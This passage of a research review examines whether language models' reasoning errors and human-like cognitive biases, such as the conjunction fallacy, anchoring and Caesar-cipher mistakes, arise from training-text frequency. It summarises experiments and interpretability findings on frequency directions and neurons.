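Other work supports using token counts as a sign of difficulty. In *GIM* (2026), a test drawing on several kinds of thinking, average token use rose steadily and roughly exponentially with question difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens models used with the time people took on the same questions. Longer questions take longer to read, so the study controlled for question length. The relationship remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

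Token counts can still mislead, in three ways that matter here:

- **Differences between models.** In *OckBench* (2025), the small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens and got 21.5% of problems right, while a much larger model in the same family averaged 26,200 and got 67.5%. Comparisons are safest within one model.
- **Giving up.** *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes reasoning models whose token use rose with the complexity of a puzzle and then fell beyond a certain point. A 2026 study, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), found a similar decline in failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 101,700 tokens on the easiest level to 73,900 on the hardest.
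- **Redundant reasoning.** A model may reach the answer early and keep writing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) therefore defines difficulty as the shortest stretch of reasoning that is enough for the model to answer correctly.

Giving up is a problem mainly on tasks that models often fail. It matters much less for o1 on the acronym task, where accuracy was almost perfect and only the token counts could reveal a difference. Redundant reasoning is harder to rule out, because nobody outside OpenAI could read o1's chain of thought.

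### Cipher tests since 2025

Later tests included models whose reasoning is visible. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) used 25 English phrases such as "good deeds bring joy" and 25 nonsense phrases such as "olksad twuqwej". When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it decoded every English phrase at a shift of 3 but only 28% of the nonsense phrases. At a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the English phrases and 32% of the nonsense phrases.

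One of its errors is a real case of the STAZ problem. GPT-4o correctly decoded the letters r, a, k, i, b and o, and then gave the word as "ranker".

Where the errors occur also fits a preference for likely text. Across encoding and decoding, GPT-4o got the first letter right about as often for nonsense as for English, and slightly more often for nonsense at three of the four shifts. By the third letter, it was less accurate on nonsense at every shift. The first letter does little to narrow down what follows, but each further letter makes some continuations much more likely than others.

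QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeatedly wrote that its decodings of nonsense might be wrong because they were not English, and it reached its length limit before giving an answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded "rakibo zlmqwe" correctly, but only after a long passage that repeatedly said the result made no sense in English. This suggests that o1's extra tokens on unlikely answers might have included similar passages.

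These observations are weak evidence. Musawi and Lu ran a compressed version of QwQ-32B with a limit of 1,024 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model, and tried R1 on only one phrase because its servers were unstable. The doubts are also reasonable. Most coded messages decode to English, so checking for English usually catches mistakes.

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *CipherBank*. They gave models three examples of coded text with solutions, and the models had to work out the cipher before decoding a new message. The models often replaced words with synonyms, which suggests that they decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. A synonym may share no letters with the original word, so these errors depart further from the original than turning "owl" into "own".

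To test this, the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Accuracy fell from 59% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 24% to 6% for o1-mini, a small reasoning model. The reasoning model lost a larger share of its accuracy, so training for reasoning had not made it immune to the noise.

The results for different ciphers fit the frequency explanation less well. Atbash, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, is presumably rarer in text than rot-13. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, did much better on rot-13. But o1 did better on Atbash (79%, against 60% on rot-13), as did o1-mini (68%, against 46%). The models had to identify the cipher as well as apply it, and Atbash may be easier to identify from examples. Still, none of these scores is close to 100%, so they are better evidence than o1's perfect acronyms that a reasoning model can do well on a rarer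 task.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the seven-letter words and tested all 25 shifts, but only with words from the most likely bin. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored 79.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored between 93.6% and 98.4%, doing better when allowed more reasoning. More detailed instructions, which the models wrote themselves after seeing sample questions, helped most on the less common shifts.

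These figures don't measure the effect of answer probability, because the study left out the unlikely words. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. No published study appears to have repeated the five-bin design on the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether they still do worse on "xcbrouw" than on "mariner". Given how well o3-mini already did on likely words, such a study would probably need to use longer or harder messages, or compare token counts, to detect a difference.

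### Does reasoning remove the prior or outweigh it?

Reasoning could reduce these errors without changing the prior. In the invented "owl" example, writing out the last letter as "l" might strengthen the evidence for "owl" from 18:1 to 900:1. That would outweigh the prior, which would still be 100:1 against "owl".

Training for reasoning might also weaken the prior, since it rewards an unusual correct answer as much as an ordinary one. If so, unlikely answers should be no harder than likely ones, even when the model has little evidence. If reasoning only outweighs the prior, the old errors should return when the evidence is weak.

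The o1 results fit the second possibility better. Its errors on rare tasks came back when the tasks became harder, and it needed more tokens to reach unlikely answers. But o1 is more than two years old, and developers have trained later models much more heavily on reasoning.

The prior can also affect the reasoning. McCoy and colleagues suggested that o1's sensitivity to probability might arise at two points: when it generates text, as in any language model, and when it chooses between lines of reasoning, if it tends to choose those that lead to plausible answers. The doubts that QwQ-32B and R1 expressed are a visible example of the second. Longer reasoning would then provide more evidence but also more chances to reject a correct answer because it looks odd.

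A more direct approach is to take the evidence away and see what remains. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no clue, so all 26 options (including no shift) were equally plausible. The researchers treated a model's preference between two answers as a sum:

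observed log-odds = log-odds from the prior + log-odds from the evidence + noise

The evidence term is zero for random strings, and averaging over many strings reduces the noise, which leaves the prior. All three models favoured some shifts over others. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively link to Caesar's shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B favoured a wider range of shifts and leaned towards higher ones.

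The preferences may partly be for certain numbers rather than certain ciphers. Because they differ between models, a count of how often each shift appears in web text would not predict them all. None of the three models was trained specifically to reason. Applying the method to one model before and after such training would show whether the prior itself had changed.

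## Familiar human biases examined one by one

The cipher experiments show that a frequency prior can cause errors, but psychologists have not documented a human bias about ciphers. Each human-looking bias therefore has to be examined separately to see whether the prior causes it too. Depending on the bias, the thing that would have to be frequent in the training text might be a famous answer, a common type of problem, a sentence that many people have written, or a number.

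### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants judge which is more probable, "Linda is a bank teller" or "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". People tend to choose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. The usual explanation is the representativeness heuristic, since Linda resembles a feminist more than she does a bank teller.

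A preference for likely text doesn't obviously produce this error, because the longer option begins with the shorter one, and a string of words is always at least as probable as any longer string that begins with it. That guarantee no longer holds if the shorter option ends with a full stop after "teller". Frequency could still encourage the error, since mentions of social justice make words about feminism more likely to follow. But the problem is also famous, and texts about it usually explain the right answer, so a model should do well on the original and close variants.

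Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, gave nine models pairs of problems that had the same logic but differed in a few words. They counted the pairs in which a model solved only one of the two versions. If the wording made no difference, each version should be the solved one about equally often. Their test statistic was

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂)

where n₁₂ counts the pairs in which the model solved only the original version and n₂₁ those in which it solved only the altered one.

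One test varied whether the extra detail fitted the description. An example describes Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. In the longer option of one version, Kai works in law enforcement and participates in cultural preservation organizations. In the other version, he works in law enforcement and learns to play the ukulele. Across 400 similar pairs, GPT-4o solved only the version with the fitting detail in 5 and only the version with the unrelated detail in 360, a difference far beyond chance (z = 355/√365 = 18.6).

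Jiang and colleagues define token bias as a predictable shift in a model's answers when the wording changes but the logic does not, and they treat it as evidence against genuine reasoning. People also show token bias by that definition. Representativeness predicts such a shift when an unrelated detail replaces a fitting one, because a detail is tempting only if it fits. Many of the unrelated details were also absurd reasons or purposes for an action, which a model could reject without using the conjunction rule. This test therefore can't distinguish a heuristic from a frequency effect.

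Changing the name in a worked example is more informative. Jiang and colleagues placed a solved example before each of 500 new problems. The example was either the original Linda problem or a version about someone called Bob. Five of the models had these results when they answered directly:

| Model | Correct only after "Linda" | Correct only after "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 |
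| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |

Llama 3 70B's accuracy was 47 percentage points lower after the Bob example than after the Linda example. The problem to be solved was the same in both conditions, so representativeness can't explain the drop. Training-text frequency can explain it, because text resembling the Linda example appears many times in training data together with its solution. GPT-4o showed no such effect when it answered directly, but when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 64% after the Linda example and 22% after the Bob example.

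This is good evidence that familiarity matters, but the researchers describe the Bob version as a rephrasing, so more than the name may have changed. The result also concerns what helps a model avoid the fallacy, and doesn't explain why models commit it on new problems.

Jiang and colleagues replaced a celebrity's name with an ordinary one, such as Taylor Swift with Lauren, in 100 problems. Their full results show a significant difference in only 19 of 54 comparisons, although they write that the effect was significant throughout. Where there was a difference, models did better with the ordinary name. Both explanations predict this, because a famous name brings up more associations for people as well as in a model's output.

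In *Meaningless is better*, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) tested language models on a problem with and without its suggestive words. The problem describes a woman with long hair and a colourful coat reading in the corner of a café, and asks whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 70B each answered 20 times, and none of the 80 answers was the correct one, "an artist", though Gemini declined to choose 19 times. The researchers then replaced the suggestive words with labels, so that the choice was between "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i", and the models gave 14 correct answers out of 40. In a version that also described the labels in neutral terms, such as "a location", they gave 13.

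These totals look odd when broken down by model. Gemini gave 10 of the 14 correct answers in the first version and none in the second. GPT-4 gave one in the first and all ten in the second. Llama 2 never answered correctly. Ten runs of one prompt on one model are nearly repeats, so the improvement amounts to little more than one model in four changing its answer each time.

In a follow-up experiment, Chadimová and colleagues set out the woman's description as a table and gave it to five models, ten times each. Replacing the words with labels raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 32 out of 50. When the prompt added that the hobby 4l5i was possibly linked to the activity rfg5a, and the occupation to another label, the number fell to 14. A label like 4l5i has no history in the training text, so familiar words can't have caused these errors. A stated connection between the detail and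 the description was enough to cause them, which is closer to representativeness.

Some models also seem to get the rule itself wrong. Gemini's explanation for one wrong choice was that the extra label suggested a more specific detail and was therefore more likely. Models trained to reason did better on the original café problem. OpenAI's o3-mini answered correctly 6 times out of 10, and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking every time.

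### Cognitive reflection problems

The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models and 455 people on 150 new problems of the same three types in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. An earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), gives examples. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. The rice cooker costs $80, but the tempting answer is $160. In another, a patch of moss doubles in size every day and covers a rock after 264 days. It covers half the rock after 263 days, but the tempting answer is 132.

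| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

GPT-3 gave both tempting answers above, $160 and 132 days. These wrong answers depended on the new numbers, as the shortcut claim predicts, so GPT-3 can't have been repeating the famous answer of 10 cents. Hagendorff and Fabi also found that GPT-3 got every problem of the first type right once they removed the phrase "more than". Without that phrase, subtracting one price from the other is the correct method, so GPT-3 may have been subtracting in both cases.

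Frequency could still explain why it subtracted. Word problems that plain subtraction solves are presumably much more common than problems in which subtraction looks right but gives the wrong answer. A model that had learned the common kind well and the rare kind poorly would make these errors. In that case, "shortcut" and "effect of task frequency" would describe the same behaviour. Neither study counted the two kinds of problem in any training text, so this remains a guess.

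Larger models gave the tempting answer more often, which shows that producing it takes some skill, such as being able to halve 264. The smallest models gave it less than 5% of the time and mostly wrote something irrelevant. GPT-1, for example, answered one problem with "a lot". The share rose to 21% for a medium-sized GPT-3 model and to between 70% and 90% for the largest ones.

The errors then almost vanished. Memorized answers can't explain this, because the numbers were new, but memorized solution methods might. Every bat-and-ball problem can be solved in the same way, by subtracting the known difference from the total and halving the result. Hagendorff and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could pick up such patterns from solved examples in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 12% to 92% on the moss type after seven examples, and from 0% to 78% on the bat-and-ball type after thirty. A model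 could probably also learn these patterns from a few thousand examples in its training text.

The other possible explanation is better reasoning. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their steps, and Hagendorff and Fabi at first thought training on step-by-step reasoning was the more likely cause. They thought it unlikely that OpenAI had trained the models on the test itself. But an experiment in the published version weakens the reasoning explanation. When the prompt demanded the shortest possible answer with no reasoning, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4 fell only from 95% to 88%, and its tempting answers rose from 0% to 10%. Written reasoning therefore accounts for at most a small part of the improvement. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the models answer from well-developed intuitions, which in people come from earlier exposure to similar problems. That is close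 to a frequency explanation of why the bias disappeared, but OpenAI has not released the training data that could confirm it.

The same study used 50 questions with a false assumption, such as "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" Psychologists call these semantic illusions. The classic example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. GPT-3 accepted the false assumption in 72% of the questions, even though it answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

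Frequency offers a fairly specific account of these errors. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people rarely reply to a question by challenging it, so models have seen few examples of such replies. Consistent with this, asking GPT-3 to check the question for invalid assumptions raised its share of correct answers from 18% to 54%, and giving it ten or more solved examples raised the share to over 64%. The examples were about unrelated facts, so they mainly taught the model that challenging the question was an acceptable reply. However, a reminder to check the question might also help people who answer in a hurry.

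GPT-3's close match with human errors on these tests was not typical. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) found that most of the wrong answers models gave to a set of classic tasks differed from the ones people give. Human-like errors were most common in GPT-3.5, at 21.7% of all responses. Any explanation based on human shortcuts would need a separate account of the other errors.

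### Availability

In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on availability, people wrongly judged that more English words begin with "k" than have "k" as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, looked for something similar in Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. They asked for short functions that combined two operations, such as squaring and adding. Programmers more often square numbers and then add them, for example to calculate a distance, than add numbers and then square the sum. Across 12 combinations, Codex was right 50% of the time when the request had the usual order and 17% when it had the reverse. Where reversing the order led to an error, 75% of the outputs were the solution for the usual order. For instance, when asked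 to square the sum of its inputs, Codex correctly named the function "square_sum" but wrote code that added the squares.

A frequency prior predicts these errors, which resemble "owl" turning into "own". But the sample is small: if Codex wrote one program per combination, the two percentages represent six and two correct programs. Jones and Steinhardt also conjectured that the usual order is more common on GitHub, the code-sharing site that supplied much of Codex's training data, but they did not count how often each order appears there.

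Even counting how often something appears in the training text would not separate frequency from availability here. In people, how easily something comes to mind does not always match how often it occurs, as the "k" experiment shows. Researchers can measure the two separately, for instance by asking people to list words. For a model, the nearest equivalent of coming to mind easily is being a high-probability output, and training sets that probability according to what is common in text, so the two explanations make the same prediction. The comparison with people is also loose, because Codex had to write a program, not judge how common anything was.

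Attribute substitution, the habit of answering an easier question than the one asked, inspired two of Jones and Steinhardt's other tests. In one, they asked Codex for a function that added its inputs but had a misleading name, such as "product_plus_2". Codex had solved all the original problems, but with a misleading name it solved fewer than 5% and followed the name in 52% to 80% of cases. Jones and Steinhardt themselves suggest a frequency explanation, that code on GitHub may match a function's name more often than its description.

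In the other test, Codex had to write code that deleted only the files that used every software package on a list. With one or two packages on the list, it was right for 90% of prompts. With three or more, its code deleted the wrong files for at least 80%. As the list grew, Codex increasingly checked only for the first package. It could have been using a shortcut to simplify hard problems, but training-text frequency could also explain the decline if code that checks for many things at once is rare.

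### Judging whether one statement follows from another

If Google bought YouTube, then Google owns YouTube. The reverse doesn't follow, since a company can own something it built itself. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B could judge if a premise entails a conclusion, using pairs like this.

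The researchers suspected that models label a conclusion as entailed by its premise when the conclusion is attested, meaning that it probably appeared in the training text. To test this, they kept each conclusion and replaced the verb phrase of its premise with a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. After this change, nearly every "entailed" label was an error. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to make that error when the conclusion was attested.

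In a second experiment, McKenna and colleagues changed the names in each inference without changing its logic. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid for any other country and food. The table shows the percentage of valid inferences that each model accepted.

| Names in the statements | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
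| Placeholders such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| Random rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| Random common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

All three models did worse with random common names than with random rare ones, the opposite of what we would expect if rare inputs were simply harder. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names work like an index to memorized statements, and that models are worse at drawing new inferences about names that appeared often in their training text. Hu and colleagues give a similar account, in which a salient cue triggers a task that often accompanied it in training.

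The models' reliance on attested conclusions strongly affected their performance. On McKenna and colleagues' scale, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0% when the right answer agreed with attestation and 10.8% when it didn't. LLaMA fell from 65.5% to 8.1%, and PaLM from 79.1% to 31.5%. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference. LLaMA and PaLM had no post-training, so pretraining must be enough to produce the effect.

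The heuristic counterpart is belief bias, people's tendency to accept an argument because they believe its conclusion. McKenna and colleagues couldn't search the training text, so they measured attestation by asking each model whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. Belief bias also depends on what the model treats as true, so the experiments don't rule it out. Separating attestation from belief would require statements that are common in text but that the model rates as false, such as popular myths. So far, the experiments show that in these models, knowledge of the conclusion overrides the premise, as it often does in people.

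McKenna and colleagues found a second effect that is harder to describe as a human bias. Models answered yes more often when the premise had rarer wording than the conclusion. Answering this way would often be correct, because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones and a specific statement often entails a general one, as "she sprints" entails "she runs". The researchers estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books, so the estimates did not depend on the models' answers. They also replaced names with placeholders to block memorized facts, and used random premises so that yes was nearly always wrong. The three models were still 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to answer yes when the premise had the rarer wording.

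This is some of the most direct evidence for the frequency explanation on any reasoning task, but the generality of the conclusions could explain part of the result. A general conclusion is true in more cases than a specific one, so a model that responded to meaning might also accept it more often. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random pairs were in fact valid, and valid pairs are probably more common when the conclusion is general.

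### Anchoring

In Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring experiment, people saw a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

A fixed preference for common numbers can't produce that difference. Suppose a model prefers some answers to others whatever the prompt says. Its choice between 50% and 20%, for example, is then a sum of two terms:

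log-odds of 50 over 20 = fixed preference for 50 over 20 + effect of the anchor

Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 while keeping the question the same does not change the first term. That term can affect how high the estimates are, but not how much they shift with the anchor. Frequency therefore does not explain the shift, although it did explain why GPT-4 favoured common numbers such as 30 when counting.

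Anchoring might still be explained by how often numbers follow similar numbers in text, rather than by how often particular numbers appear. People who mention a number often repeat it or mention a similar one soon afterwards, so a text predictor would probably learn to make recent numbers more likely. This explanation predicts that the model will copy the anchor, whereas the human heuristic predicts that an estimate starts at the anchor and moves some way from it.

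Jones and Steinhardt tested GPT-3 for anchoring with 14 questions about quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, using anchors 20% or 50% above or below the true answer. With the 50% anchors, GPT-3's estimate moved towards the anchor 43% of the time and away from it 11% of the time, and another 32% of its answers were gibberish. The revised estimate matched the anchor exactly 67% of the time, but it also often fell between the anchor and the original estimate. However, the prompt stated as a fact that the river was longer than a certain number of miles, and a sensible person would take that into account.

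*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) used numbers that carried no information. One prompt stated that a wheel had stopped at 10 or 65, asked whether some group of countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then asked for an estimate. The study calculated each model's average estimate from the probabilities it gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100, rather than collecting answers. It covered six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, and five new questions, each with two pairs of anchors 55 points apart.

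The average estimate rose with the higher anchor in 58 of 60 comparisons. The increases ranged from 1.5 points for Phi-2 on one question to 53 points for Llama 2 on another. With the original anchors of 10 and 65, the typical shift across models was about 7 points, compared with 20 in people.

An average answer can't show whether a model copied the anchor or adjusted away from it. If a model repeats the anchor with probability w and otherwise ignores it, changing the anchor by 55 points moves the average by 55w. A 7-point shift requires a w of only 0.13, and Gemma 2B's 28.7-point shift on the South American question requires 0.52. A model that adjusted partway from the anchor every time could produce the same averages. The full probability distribution over answers could distinguish the two, because copying would produce a spike at the anchor.

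Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. The method divides the prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison, the question and the anchor. It then adds the anchor to all eight combinations of the other three parts and averages the change in log-probability:

β = (1/8) × sum over the eight combinations of [log P(answer, with anchor) − log P(answer, without anchor)]

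This average is called a Banzhaf value and comes from research on voting power. The study compared the value's mean over all 101 answers under the high and low anchors. The results often did not match the shifts in the estimates. GPT-Neo's estimates rose with the higher anchor on all ten question-and-anchor combinations, but the anchor's measured contribution fell on eight of them.

If an anchor made all 101 percentages more likely by the same factor, its contribution would rise but the estimate wouldn't move. The mean contribution is therefore weak evidence of whether the anchor pulls answers towards itself, which makes the disagreement less puzzling. Valencia-Clavijo makes no claim about the models' internal workings, and the study doesn't show whether the shifts come from copying or adjustment. Its most useful finding here is that the shifts persisted with unfamiliar questions and with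 several pairs of anchors, so memory of the famous experiment can't explain them.

### Biases that persist in 2026

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured several biases in three widely used models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The largest biases concerned the order of options. In opinion questions, the models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the models chose between two items, reversing the order changed the choice in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen.

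The classic judgment biases were smaller. Huang and colleagues combined anchoring, neglect of base rates, sunk costs (sticking with a plan because of what it has already cost) and a preference for the status quo. Triggers for them moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and the researchers counted about 20% of individual answers as biased. Prompts designed to counter the biases greatly reduced the preference for first options but made the judgment biases slightly worse.

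No one has shown that training-text frequency causes either preference about order. First-listed options might be chosen more often in text, but Huang and colleagues attribute the preference in opinion questions to later training, including training on human feedback.

Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, compared 1,521 responses from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with 507 from people, in English, Hebrew and Russian. The study covered availability bias and confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes). The models did better than people on a deductive task with clear rules, but made errors resembling human ones on tasks that invite a heuristic. Availability bias therefore seems to be more persistent than confirmation bias.

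The errors also varied with the language. A shortcut based on a problem's meaning should work the same way in translation, whereas a frequency prior could differ between English, which has a vast amount of text, and Hebrew, which has about nine million speakers. But Grander and colleagues describe the interaction between model and language as unpredictable, so less text did not consistently mean more bias. They did not measure frequencies in any of the three languages.

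Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026. Avena and colleagues found that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual mistakes on classic puzzles. Taken together, the three studies suggest that biases with a well-known right answer have faded fastest. Order effects and availability have no single well-known answer that a model could learn.

### How well frequency accounts for each bias

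| Bias | Main evidence | How well frequency accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy | Models did better after the Linda example than after the Bob version (Jiang and colleagues), but errors returned with meaningless labels once the prompt linked them (Chadimová and colleagues) | Partly. It explains success on familiar versions better than the fallacy itself |
| Cognitive reflection problems | GPT-3's wrong answers followed from new numbers (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Poorly as memorized answers, plausibly as a preference for common methods |
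| Semantic illusions | Solved examples on unrelated facts helped GPT-3 challenge false questions (Hagendorff and colleagues) | Plausibly, though nobody has counted such replies in text |
| Availability | Codex wrote the program that was presumably more common (Jones and Steinhardt) | Well, but availability predicts the same errors |
| Accepting a conclusion because it is attested | Models said yes even with random premises (McKenna and colleagues) | Well, but belief bias predicts the same errors |
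| Accepting a conclusion because its wording is more common | The effect remained with names hidden and frequencies from an outside source (McKenna and colleagues) | Well, although general meaning may explain part of it |
| Anchoring | Estimates moved with the anchor while the question stayed the same (Valencia-Clavijo) | Not at all as a fixed preference for common numbers, possibly as a habit of repeating recent ones |
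| Preference for the first option | Models chose it about twice as often as chance predicts (Huang and colleagues) | Unknown. Later training is the leading suspect |

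## Where frequency acts inside the network

The experiments so far compared what went into a model with what came out. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look for the frequency prior in the computation between the two. They have found signs of it in several places, but removing it usually doesn't correct a wrong answer.

### Scores and the frequency direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. The last layer leaves a list of numbers, the final state h, which has between several hundred and several thousand entries. Each token v in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output vector w. The model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

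score(v) = h · w(v) = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

It then turns the scores, also called logits, into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(score(v)) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

Only the differences between tokens' scores affect their probabilities. A token that scores 1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one that scores 4.6 higher is about 100 times as likely, the same ratio as in the invented prior against "owl".

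A model can favour all common tokens at once if their output vectors have something in common. Suppose that each output vector is the sum of a shared part and a part of its own:

w(v) = β(v) × r + s(v)

Here r, which researchers call the frequency direction, is the same for every token, and β(v) is larger for more common tokens. A token's score is β(v) × (h · r) plus a term specific to that token. If β is 3 for a common token and 1 for a rare one, and h · r is 1.5, the first part of the score is 4.5 for the common token and 1.5 for the rare one. That difference of 3 makes the common token about 20 times as likely as the rare one if their other terms are equal. If h · r is zero, this part of the score favors neither token, and if h · r is negative, it favors the rare one.

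Real output vectors come close to this pattern. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024), Cho, Sakai and colleagues predicted the logarithm of each token's average probability from its output vector alone. In four models, from GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the vectors accounted for 86% to 89% of the variation. Editing a token's vector along the direction they found made the token up to 20 times more or less probable. On average, the actual change differed from the intended one by a factor of about 1.2 in GPT-2 and 1.9 in GPT-2 XL. In the Pythia models, the vectors reflected token frequencies very early in training, before the weights had clearly begun to settle.

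A frequency direction is not a bias in itself, because a good predictor should give common words such as "the" a high probability on average. The direction causes errors only if it still boosts common tokens when the prompt calls for a rare one.

Word frequency can act in different parts of different models. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) examined a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every final state just before scoring possible next words. Removing it made rare words more probable and common words less so. In the smallest GPT-2, the distance between the model's average output and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83 (in Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 means identical). In the largest, it rose only to 0.17, so that model must have relied mostly on other parts to match those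 frequencies.

Later training can also change which words the vector makes more likely. After Kobayashi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 further on abstracts from machine-learning papers, the correlation between the vector's effect and word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. The correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73.

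### What happens when a model is uncertain

On the Bayesian account, the prior should matter most when the evidence is weak. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The more evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, the closer its output tended to be to the overall token frequencies in its training text.

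Stolfo and colleagues traced part of this to individual neurons in the last layer. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the state, multiplied by how active the neuron is. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average and measured how much the model's predictions changed, then repeated the test while holding the scores constant along the frequency direction. For a few neurons, much of the effect disappeared in the second test, so these neurons had affected predictions largely through token frequency. They named them token-frequency neurons.

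Unexpectedly, one of these neurons works against a preference for common tokens. When it is more active, it lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which moves the model's output towards the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

The same study examined entropy neurons, which make a model less confident by shrinking all its scores together. This barely changes which token scores highest, so entropy neurons could not turn "owl" into "own". Token-frequency neurons could make that change because they raise some tokens relative to others. But Stolfo and colleagues measured prediction on ordinary text, where falling back on common words is sensible, and left question answering and reasoning to future work. The effect also varied in strength, and in GPT-2 Small,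 token-frequency neurons had much less influence than entropy neurons on how closely the output matched overall token frequencies.

### Small digits in wrong answers

Digits allow a more direct test of whether frequency causes errors, because a researcher can make every digit equally common among the correct answers. In many real collections of numbers, small leading digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number starts with the digit d as

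P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in the text collection used to train the open OLMo 2 models. They then wrote seven sets of arithmetic problems, each with more than 1,000 examples, whose correct answers contained the digits 0 to 9 equally often. The tasks were addition and subtraction, multiplication, division, evaluating a function, finding a root to the nearest whole number, solving a linear equation and continuing a number sequence.

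All six models tested, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, produced too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits instead of 10%, while 8 and 9 were scarce. The skew was stronger in an answer's first wrong digit, where it closely followed Benford's law. This resembles GPT-4's preference for common numbers when counting, except that it concerns single digits.

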